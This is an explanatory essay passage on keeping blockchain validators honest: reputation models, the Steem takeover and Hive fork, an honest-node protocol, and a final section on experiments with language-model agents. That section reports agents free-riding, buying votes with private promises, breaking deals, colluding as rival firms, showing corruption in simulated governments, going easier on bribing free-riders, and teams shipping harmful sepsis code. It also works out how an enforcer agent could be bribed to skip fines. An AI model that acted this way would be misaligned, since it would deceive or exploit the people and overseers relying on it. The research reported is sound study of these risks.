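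### Making the guard's job easy

Villagers in rural Japan shared forests that each was tempted to overuse, and it was hard to see who was taking too much. They hired detectives to catch and fine offenders. A detective could have asked for bribes, but the villagers would probably have noticed, and the detective would have lost a hard-earned reputation. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain how a concern for reputation that is too weak to protect the forest directly can still keep the detectives honest.

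In their model, people sometimes have the chance to cheat a partner who has trusted them. At other times they can contribute to an institution that punishes cheats. Honesty and contributing both cost something now, and the only benefit is that future partners who hear of it will trust the person more. In the most favourable case, the patience that someone needs to behave well is

cost of behaving well / (chance that others see it × share of rounds spent with partners × value of a partner's trust).

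Patience runs from 0 to 1, and someone with a patience of 0.9 values a reward of 1 in the next round as much as a reward of 0.9 in this round.

Suppose a person gives up 0.3 by being honest, others see that honesty 25 per cent of the time, people spend half their rounds with partners, and a partner's trust is worth 2. Honesty then requires a patience of 0.3/(0.25 × 0.5 × 2), or 1.2, which is more than anyone has, so nobody is honest. A person who contributes to the institution gives up only 0.1, and others see it 75 per cent of the time, so contributing requires a patience of only about 0.13. If 80 per cent of people contribute and the institution turns each unit into three units of punishment and monitoring, it can fine cheats 0.12 and raise the chance that others see honesty to 65 per cent. This lowers the patience that honesty requires to about 0.3.

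The effect depends on several conditions:

- contributing costs no more than honesty does, even after the institution's fines and rewards
- others see contributions at least as often as they see honesty
- the institution turns contributions into enough punishment and monitoring
- enough people are patient
- contributors are honest often enough for partners to risk trusting them.

When Lie-Panis and colleagues simulated an institution that turned each unit into only a third of a unit, it made little difference.

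In *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, Lie-Panis (2026) sums up the idea as "The guarded guard the guardians" and adds that cooperation collapses once people are too unlikely to see what others do.

Validators meet some of these conditions. They give up almost nothing by including a penalty, and anyone can see that a validator has voted for two conflicting blocks. But nobody can see whether a validator checked a block, or be sure why a penalty is missing, and an anonymous operator may have no reputation to protect.

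Bribes are a bigger problem, because the model leaves out people who subvert the institution for their own gain. If a guard has to turn down a bribe of 0.7, the cost of doing the job properly rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The patience needed is then above 1, so even the most patient guard would take the bribe.

### When users leave the cartel behind

A cartel that controls every vote on a blockchain still can't make people use that blockchain. Users, developers and businesses can agree to continue from a version of the ledger on which the cartel has lost its stake. This agreement is called social consensus, and it gives users a power like that of Hurwicz's voters.

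Somebody first has to notice the cartel. Suppose a thousand users would each gain 10 if the community removed it, and watching the validators closely enough to catch it costs 50. Together the users would gain 10,000, but no single user would pay 50 to gain 10.

Next, some users have to switch first. Suppose the new version succeeds if at least 300 users switch early, and each of them loses 3 in time and trade by doing so. Everyone else can switch later and lose nothing.

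| Other users who switch early | Wait | Switch early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 298 | 0 | −3 |
| 299 | 0 | +7 |
| 300 to 999 | +10 | +7 |

Exactly 300 users switching early is an equilibrium, but so is nobody switching early. Even when the switch succeeds, the 300 who switch early end up with 7, while the 700 who wait end up with 10. Those who wait are second-order free-riders, because they use the blockchain honestly but leave others to punish the cartel. Someone could punish them for waiting, but doing so would also reduce the punisher's payoff.

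Each user could promise to switch only if 299 others made the same promise. This would protect them from losing 3 in a failed attempt, but each would still rather be among the 700 who don't switch.

Large users have more reason to act. An exchange with a hundred times as much at stake as an ordinary user would gain 1,000, so it would pay 50 to watch the validators. The community would then depend on a few businesses, whose interests may differ from its own.

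Social consensus is also too expensive for small offences. The early switchers pay 900 in total, nine times the seventh agent's deposit. Users might accept that cost to undo a large theft, but probably not to enforce one penalty of 100.

### How Steem split in two

Steem is a blockchain for social media, and its best-known application, Steemit, pays people for popular posts. Coin holders elect 20 block producers, who act as validators, and 17 of them must approve any change to the rules. The company Steemit Inc. held about 20 per cent of the coins from before the launch and had promised not to vote with them.

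In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain TRON, bought Steemit, the company behind the Steem blockchain. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Steem's block producers then changed the software to stop five accounts, including the company's, from voting or moving coins, and that on 2 March newcomers replaced all twenty producers within an hour and lifted the restrictions.

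Sun had help from cryptocurrency exchanges. The Block's *Tron takeover?* quotes a community member who accused them of using customers' deposits. Ethereum co-founder Buterin called it a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges offered customers convenience and took their votes in return. According to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), Huobi and Binance denied claims of bribery and withdrew their votes. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) reports that Binance's chief executive said the exchange was neutral, although he had approved its support for the takeover.

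Steem's voting rules made the takeover easier. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues explain in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that a holder can vote for up to 30 candidates and give each of them the full weight of their coins. Someone with 100 coins can give 100 votes to each of 20 candidates. On TRON, where voters have to divide their weight, each candidate would get only 5.

The community needed to keep only four of the twenty seats to block changes to the rules. Holders with a total of 101 coins could have done this against an attacker with 100 by all voting for the same four candidates. They needed to coordinate as well as have enough coins, and holders who didn't vote were relying on those who did.

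On 20 March, eighteen days after the takeover, the former producers split off a new blockchain called Hive. It copied Steem's ledger but excluded the coins that Steemit Inc. had held. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2024) adds that Hive's producers froze or confiscated the funds of those behind the takeover. Hive also delays when new voting power takes effect, which gives the community time to respond to another takeover attempt. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Top blockchain game Splinterlands is moving from Steem to Hive* reports that Splinterlands, Steem's most popular application, joined the move.

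The people who organized the split had private reasons for it, since the producers had lost their positions in the takeover. Ordinary users had to do little, because Hive copied their existing accounts. These conditions may be why social consensus worked here despite the temptation to leave the work to others.

Leaving was still harder for some people. Ba and colleagues found that groups on the edge of the network were more likely to move, while users in groups closely linked by payments were more likely to stay. They suggest that people influence one another more strongly through money than through social contact. Another explanation is that people who trade with each other lose more if only some of them leave.

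Hive, the new blockchain, spread voting power more widely than Steem did after the takeover, but less widely than Steem had before it, according to the measure that Li, Xu and colleagues developed.

Who was punishing whom is also debatable. Steem's producers restricted the coins Sun had bought, even though he had not yet voted with them, and Hive's producers later took funds without a trial. A community that can cancel a cartel's stake by social consensus can also cancel the stake of anyone else it distrusts.

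A similar dispute on the blockchain EOSIO ended without a takeover. In December 2021 the company that had launched EOSIO planned to transfer its early coins to another company, and the block producers stopped the transfer. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the outcome to EOSIO's stronger resistance to takeovers, though the company's coins were also only about 6 per cent of the supply.

### One honest record keeper

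Social consensus may require hundreds of people to act, but *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) shows how much a single honest participant can achieve even if no validator is honest. "SMR" stands for state machine replication, which means keeping identical records on many computers.

In the model, an attacker can control 33 validators in a network of a hundred. The other 67 care only about money and may take bribes or collude. The honest participant is a full node, a computer that stores blocks with their signatures and sends them to anyone who asks. It has no stake or vote and is not paid. It must have been online since the start and every user must be able to reach it, but nobody has to know which of the full nodes it is.

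Suppose messages take at most one second. When a user's software receives a block with 67 signatures, it forwards the block to the full nodes and waits two seconds. The honest node gets the block within the first second, and its copy reaches every other online user within the next. If a conflicting block arrives in that time, the software accepts neither.

A cartel might try to show a shop a version of the ledger in which it pays for goods, and show an exchange a version in which it still has the money. If it sends both at once, the shop and the exchange see the conflict and refuse to confirm either. If it waits until the shop has accepted the payment, the exchange has already received the shop's version and won't confirm the other. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that two honest users never accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do. The cartels that Chung and Liu-Zhang describe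 would then gain nothing from trying to spend the same money twice.

The cartel could still halt the system, because a user who has seen two conflicting versions permanently stops confirming new blocks. Out of 100 validators, any two groups of 67 share at least 34, so at least one self-interested validator has to sign both versions along with the attacker's 33. If each stake is 1,000, the attacker loses 33,000 and has to pay that validator almost another 1,000. This assumes that the offenders lose their stakes, which Chung and Liu-Zhang's cartel prevents.

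### How much the attacker can censor

The honest node can't make validators include a transaction. The design therefore splits the fees in each block equally among the 67 validators whose signatures finalize it, so each validator that signs a block omitting a transaction loses a share of that transaction's fee.

Suppose the pending transactions carry fees of 67, so a full block pays each signer 1. The attacker provides 33 of the signatures and uses the fees from those signatures to compensate the other 34 signers for their losses.

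| Fees left out | Attacker's earnings | Compensation for the other signers | Needed from the attacker's own funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.2 | 15.2 | Nothing |
| 33 | 16.7 | Slightly more than 16.7 | Almost nothing |
| 40 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 7 |

Using rewards alone, the attacker can therefore censor less than 33/67 (about 49 per cent) of the available fees in every block. An attacker who provides only ten of the signatures can censor less than 10/67 (about 15 per cent). Censoring more than this costs the attacker the full value of the extra fees.

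The limit protects only transactions with large fees. An attacker with 33 signatures cannot use rewards to pay for censoring a transaction whose fee is at least 33/34 of all the other pending fees combined. If the other fees total 67, the nine honest agents would need to attach a fee of about 65 to the seventh agent's penalty. If they attached 75, an attacker willing to spend another 100 could delay the penalty by about twenty blocks at most. On a busy blockchain the other fees could be far higher, and an attacker could keep an ordinary payment off the chain for ever.

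For these results, Avarikioti and colleagues assume that blocks can hold any number of transactions. They leave open whether the limit on censorship still holds when block space is scarce. They also assume a known maximum message delay, because otherwise a warning could arrive after a user has confirmed a block.

When the set of validators changes over time, users also have a small duty to connect often enough to keep up. Validators who have left and recovered their stakes have no stake left to lose, so they can profit from selling signatures on a false history at any price above zero. A user who has been offline for longer than stakes remain at risk may be unable to tell the false history from the true one. The honest node can't help, because the user doesn't know which node is honest.

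### Who would keep the records unpaid?

Avarikioti and colleagues assume that the honest node exists, but don't explain why anyone would run it. An exchange, a shop or the owner of one of the ten agents may keep a copy of the ledger anyway, but serving that copy to everyone, without interruption since the blockchain began, is a larger commitment.

Only one volunteer is needed, but there may be none. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose running the node costs 5, and everyone loses 100 if nobody runs it. If people decide independently and each volunteers with the same probability, each is indifferent between volunteering and declining only when there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody else will volunteer. With two people, each declines 5 per cent of the time, so both decline only 0.25 per cent of the time. With a thousand people, the chance that all of them decline rises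 to about 5 per cent.

Reputation could help if users thanked or paid those who ran reliable nodes. But users would have trouble knowing whom to reward, because a node can behave well for years and then fail to pass on the one block that matters. Still, Ethereum seems to have found enough volunteers to run its slashers.

### Comparing the effort

| How the chain ends | Who has to make an effort | How often | What can defeat it |
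|---|---|---|---|
| Guards watch each other | Every guard, for pay or advancement | Constantly | Guards who collude |
| People expect others to obey | Nobody beyond their ordinary duties | While the rule lasts | A change in expectations |
| Reputation supports an institution | Many people, a little each | Regularly | Large bribes or hidden conduct |
| Users change the ledger | Some watchers and organizers, then many users | Rarely | Free-riding or disagreement |
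| A node keeps honest records | One volunteer, and users who forward blocks and wait | Constantly | Nobody volunteering |

The first two endings require the least goodwill, but they offer little protection once 67 validators have formed a cartel, because the validators meant to enforce the rules are then breaking them, and each expects the others to do the same. Reputation still works then only if outsiders can see what the cartel is doing and its members have something to lose.

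Relying on the honest node requires fewer volunteers than the other remaining endings. It protects users from conflicting ledgers without requiring them to organize, but it can't restart the system after a freeze. Avarikioti and colleagues note that earlier recovery methods need an honest majority of validators to return. Without that majority, users would have to agree on which version to continue from, and some of them would again have to act first.

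## Whether AI agents punish, and whether they can be trusted to enforce

AI agents could take over some of this work. The ten agents that share a dataset could punish a cheater themselves instead of relying on the contract, and agents built on language models could run validators or judge disputed entries. Researchers have tested both roles, though mostly in games unrelated to blockchains.

### Joining the institution but rarely punishing

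Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between an institution that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each institution's pot by 1.6 and divided it among the members. Members of the sanctioning institution received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the member punished.

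| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
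| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The first four models in the table answer without reasoning at length. They never free-rode, and three of them almost always joined the sanctioning institution, but they rewarded far more often than they punished. That makes sense in a group where everyone contributes, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. But these groups had no persistent free-rider, so the results don't show whether the agents would have paid to punish one.

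The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, free-rode more than half the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to the game's selfish equilibrium than those in groups where it grew. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff." Its arithmetic was right, since a token contributed in a group of seven returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor.

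Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead a model to make choices that benefit the individual but hurt the group. Their o3-mini results only partly support this. When they raised the model's reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6, but the share of free-riding also rose from 7 to 30 per cent. They could afford only one run at high effort, compared with five for most other models.

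### Agents with orders to punish

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, wrote the duty to punish into the agents' instructions. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B ate out in two groups of four and split the bill, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each. They took four strategies from Boyd and Richerson:

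- moralists order the cheap meal and punish both defectors and non-punishers
- cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish only defectors
- easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish
- reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them.

After each meal, an agent compared its earnings with those of another agent picked at random. If the other agent had earned d more, the first copied the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). An agent that had earned 2 less therefore copied 88 per cent of the time, and one with equal earnings copied half the time.

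In two simulations, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the model decide how much the punisher and the target each lost. Reluctant cooperators came to dominate both, in one case by the second meal. In the other four simulations, the punisher lost 1 and the target lost either 3 or 6, and moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the defectors every time. The researchers suggest that the model's own penalties were too small to make defecting unprofitable. A smart contract avoids this problem if its developers set the deposit high enough in advance.

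The simulations show that punishers can spread when fines are large enough, much as Boyd and Richerson's mathematics predicts. Because the agents were assigned their strategies and followed them without error, the simulations don't show that agents would punish without orders. With only eight agents and one simulation per setting, chance could have determined which kind of punisher did best.

### Fines that deter nobody

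Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, let the agents decide whether to punish. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. In one version, an agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another member anonymously. Teo tested agents running on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
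|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The option to punish raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered these agents' contributions at every size. At three sizes, agents punished generous members more than stingy ones. People often do this out of revenge, but the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to whether someone had punished them in the previous round. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

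The largest model aimed its fines at low contributors, but contributions didn't rise. A likely reason is that these models hardly react to events during the game, and a fine can deter only a player who changes course after receiving one. When nobody can punish, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose slightly. Teo warns that the pattern of who punished whom was unstable, and even the largest of these models is small.

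### Voluntary punishment in a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares voluntary punishment with other ways of keeping traders honest. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3, told to care only about their own earnings, traded for 200 rounds. Each could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and earned 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to barter. A partner could take its goods and send nothing back. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

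| Rule | Average honest agent's total earnings |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Top-down governance | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Voluntary punishment | 685 |

Under voluntary punishment, an agent could spend 1 to take 3 from anyone. Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the poor result, can't fully explain it. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one with talk only. Instead, agents earned 189 in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived, against 318 with talk only. Perhaps the agents spent heavily on punishing one another, or perhaps the threat of punishment discouraged trade. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists "punishment cascades" among the dangers of agent societies.

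Under top-down governance, a program examined every agent's record each round. If an agent had cheated in more than 40 per cent of its trades over the last five rounds, for instance, the program issued a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a three-round suspension. Agents earned only 7 per cent more than with talk alone, a gap small enough that it could be luck, since each rule was run only once. The gap between governance and voluntary punishment is less likely to be luck.

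The binding contracts most resemble the ten agents' deposits, because software automatically took 6 from any agent that broke a contract and gave it to the victim. Even so, agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. Automatic penalties can apply only to agents that agree to a contract, and the agents often refused to sign or let offers lapse. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

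Mediation worked by preventing cheating. When both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it exchanged the goods, so neither could hold anything back. It charged no fee, and agents used it for 58 per cent of trades.

### Giving an agent power over others

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) let only one agent in each group of five, the manager, punish the four workers. The groups played 20 rounds of a public goods game, usually with five trials per set-up. Only the manager saw what each member contributed. Each round, it could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token it spent took 3 from a worker or gave a worker 3. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

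Grok agents contributed in 16 per cent of turns without a manager and in every turn with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, but in that comparison only the groups with managers could exchange messages. In another of their tests, messages without a manager raised Grok's rate to about 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. Qwen's rate with a manager was between 56 and 76 per cent, so messages may account for most of the improvement. The measure is also generous, since it counts a contribution of even one token.

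In groups that elected their managers, agents could send private messages offering rewards in return for votes. When the job carried a salary of 5 tokens a round, such offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns among Qwen agents and from 20 to 24 among Claude agents. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents, which had made none before, began making them. GPT-4o agents never did. Myerson's officials needed valuable rewards to keep them honest, but here the salary gave agents a reason to buy the office by promising to use its powers for their voters. The two sides kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

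Elections rarely replaced managers. In groups running on a single model, the first elected manager won all 27 later votes, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. This is only indirect evidence against Hurwicz's hope that voters can remove corrupt supervisors, because members of the mixed groups contributed in at least 99 per cent of turns and so had little reason to want a new manager.

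Hiding who had punished whom also changed behaviour slightly. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents broke no promises about their contributions when everyone could see the manager's punishments, but broke 2 to 4 per cent of them when punishment was anonymous. Qwen agents broke about 21 per cent in both cases. With so few trials and no estimates of error, the small differences may be due to chance.

### When everyone is responsible for checking

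An enforcer can also fail without acting in its own interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent, at $4,000 each, and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

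The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and ran most combinations about 30 times. Teams put cost first more often. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model that works safely in a team on one task may not on another.

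To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents beat teams by 24 points on average. Adjusting for testing reduced the gap to 18 points, also adjusting for noticing the harm reduced it to 17, and also adjusting for trying to fix it reduced it to 4. Failing to act on a harm that agents had noticed seems to have mattered more than failing to look for one, although the size of each reduction depends on the order of the adjustments. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

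The result is similar to validators leaving checking to others, but the cause is different. Validators save money by skipping checks, while the coders had nothing to gain and mostly kept to the narrow jobs the manager had given them. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and point out that people often want an agent to stay within its assigned job.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program didn't reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over an ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document.

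On a blockchain, all hundred validators share responsibility for every block, which is close to the arrangement that failed here. But putting one validator in charge of checking would give the seventh agent a single target to bribe. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) found some evidence that dividing authority keeps agents honest. In its simulated governments, agents played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, and another language model looked for corruption in the transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, clear abuse of office appeared in 60 per cent of runs under a federal structure and in none under a structure with shared authority and collective oversight. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 42 and 30 per cent. One small Qwen model was corrupt in every run under every structure. The structures also differed in other ways, so shared authority may not explain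 the gap.

### Referees that want nothing

Several designs for governing agent markets avoid the choice between one enforcer and many by making the enforcer part of the software. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one such design on pairs of agents that acted as rival firms. The firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between themselves. The researchers ran 90 games under each set of rules, using six combinations of models.

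Without governance, half the games ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. Under the third set of rules, a public rulebook listed the offences, the penalties and how to regain good standing. A component called the Oracle searched market results for evidence of collusion, and another called the Controller applied the listed penalties and recorded them in a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 games (5.6 per cent). The top-down governance in Ng and Shen's market was adapted from this design.

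The Oracle and the Controller have no earnings to protect and nobody can pay them, so the experiment tested the rules on the assumption that enforcement works. The punishment funds in the evolutionary models had the same advantage.

Suppose instead that the Controller is an agent with a deposit of 100, and that two firms would gain 20 in total by colluding. If someone notices a missing fine 10 per cent of the time and the Controller then loses its deposit, failing to fine the firms costs it 10 on average. The firms can offer it 15, and all three profit. Raising the deposit above 200 would prevent this.

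The deposit could be smaller if missing fines were easier to notice. The rulebook and the market results are public, so anyone could work out which fines were due. If someone noticed 90 per cent of the missing ones, a deposit of 23 would be enough. This advantage disappears when deciding whether firms colluded takes judgement, and *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* names attribution as an open problem. Noticing missing fines also requires someone to check for them and a log that the Controller can't alter. If the log is kept on a blockchain, validators decide which fines it contains.

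### Has anyone offered an AI validator a bribe?

There seems to be no published test in which a language-model agent runs a blockchain validator and receives a bribe. The closest is Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game, in which GPT-5.6 Luna leaders instructed to maximize their own earnings were more lenient toward free-riders who offered payments.

Agents resisted influence much better in a professional role. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude models, as assistants to a human auditor. Each agent estimated a figure in a company's accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid bills. Management gave two explanations for its low figure, but documents supported only one, so the evidence pointed to an estimate halfway between management's figure and the audit team's.

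The auditor's boss, a colleague or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. In some versions the finance chief added that the company would soon be hiring and that the auditor "would have a good chance if this audit goes well." Across 6,480 replies, no model gave in significantly to the client's requests for a lower estimate. The job hint made agents less likely to yield, and nearly all the models reported it to someone more senior, but only some made such a report when the boss hinted at a promotion.

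A bribed validator would be in a different position from the agent, which had nothing to gain because the hinted job would have gone to the human auditor. Auditors also have explicit rules about gifts and job offers, which the models may have learned in training. Wang found that models differed most where those rules leave room for judgement. The agent could also pass the problem to a superior, which a validator doesn't have.

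Two other studies come close. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents can earn rewards by accepting a partner's work without seeing the complete log that their rules require. The researchers then stop the rewards to see whether the habit lasts. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a society with a judge whose instructions include a slot labelled "corruption_secret". This suggests that the researchers could write corruption into the role rather than offer the judge a bribe it could refuse.

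### Old models, and validators that think alike

The experiments on voluntary punishment used models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers have tested newer models mainly in studies of enforcement and pressure. Srinivasan and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and Wang tested GPT-6, but neither study let agents give up resources to punish a cheat. The finding that reasoning models free-ride more comes from early 2025 and may not hold for models with different training.

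None of these experiments gave an agent a stake it could lose or a vote on a block, so applying their results to validators is an inference. The instructions probably matter a great deal. Agents told to maximize their earnings sold leniency, while agents working for an auditor reported an improper hint. Someone who runs a validator for profit might well tell an agent to maximize earnings. Such an agent could also read the terms of a bribery contract and calculate whether to accept, which few human operators bother to do. Operators' habit of running standard software may now protect blockchains, and agents that made these calculations could weaken that habit.

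Validators running on the same model are another risk. The quorum of 67 protects the ten agents because a briber normally has to persuade many validators with different owners, reasons and fears. If 34 of the hundred ran on one model with similar instructions, an offer that persuaded one would probably persuade the other 33.
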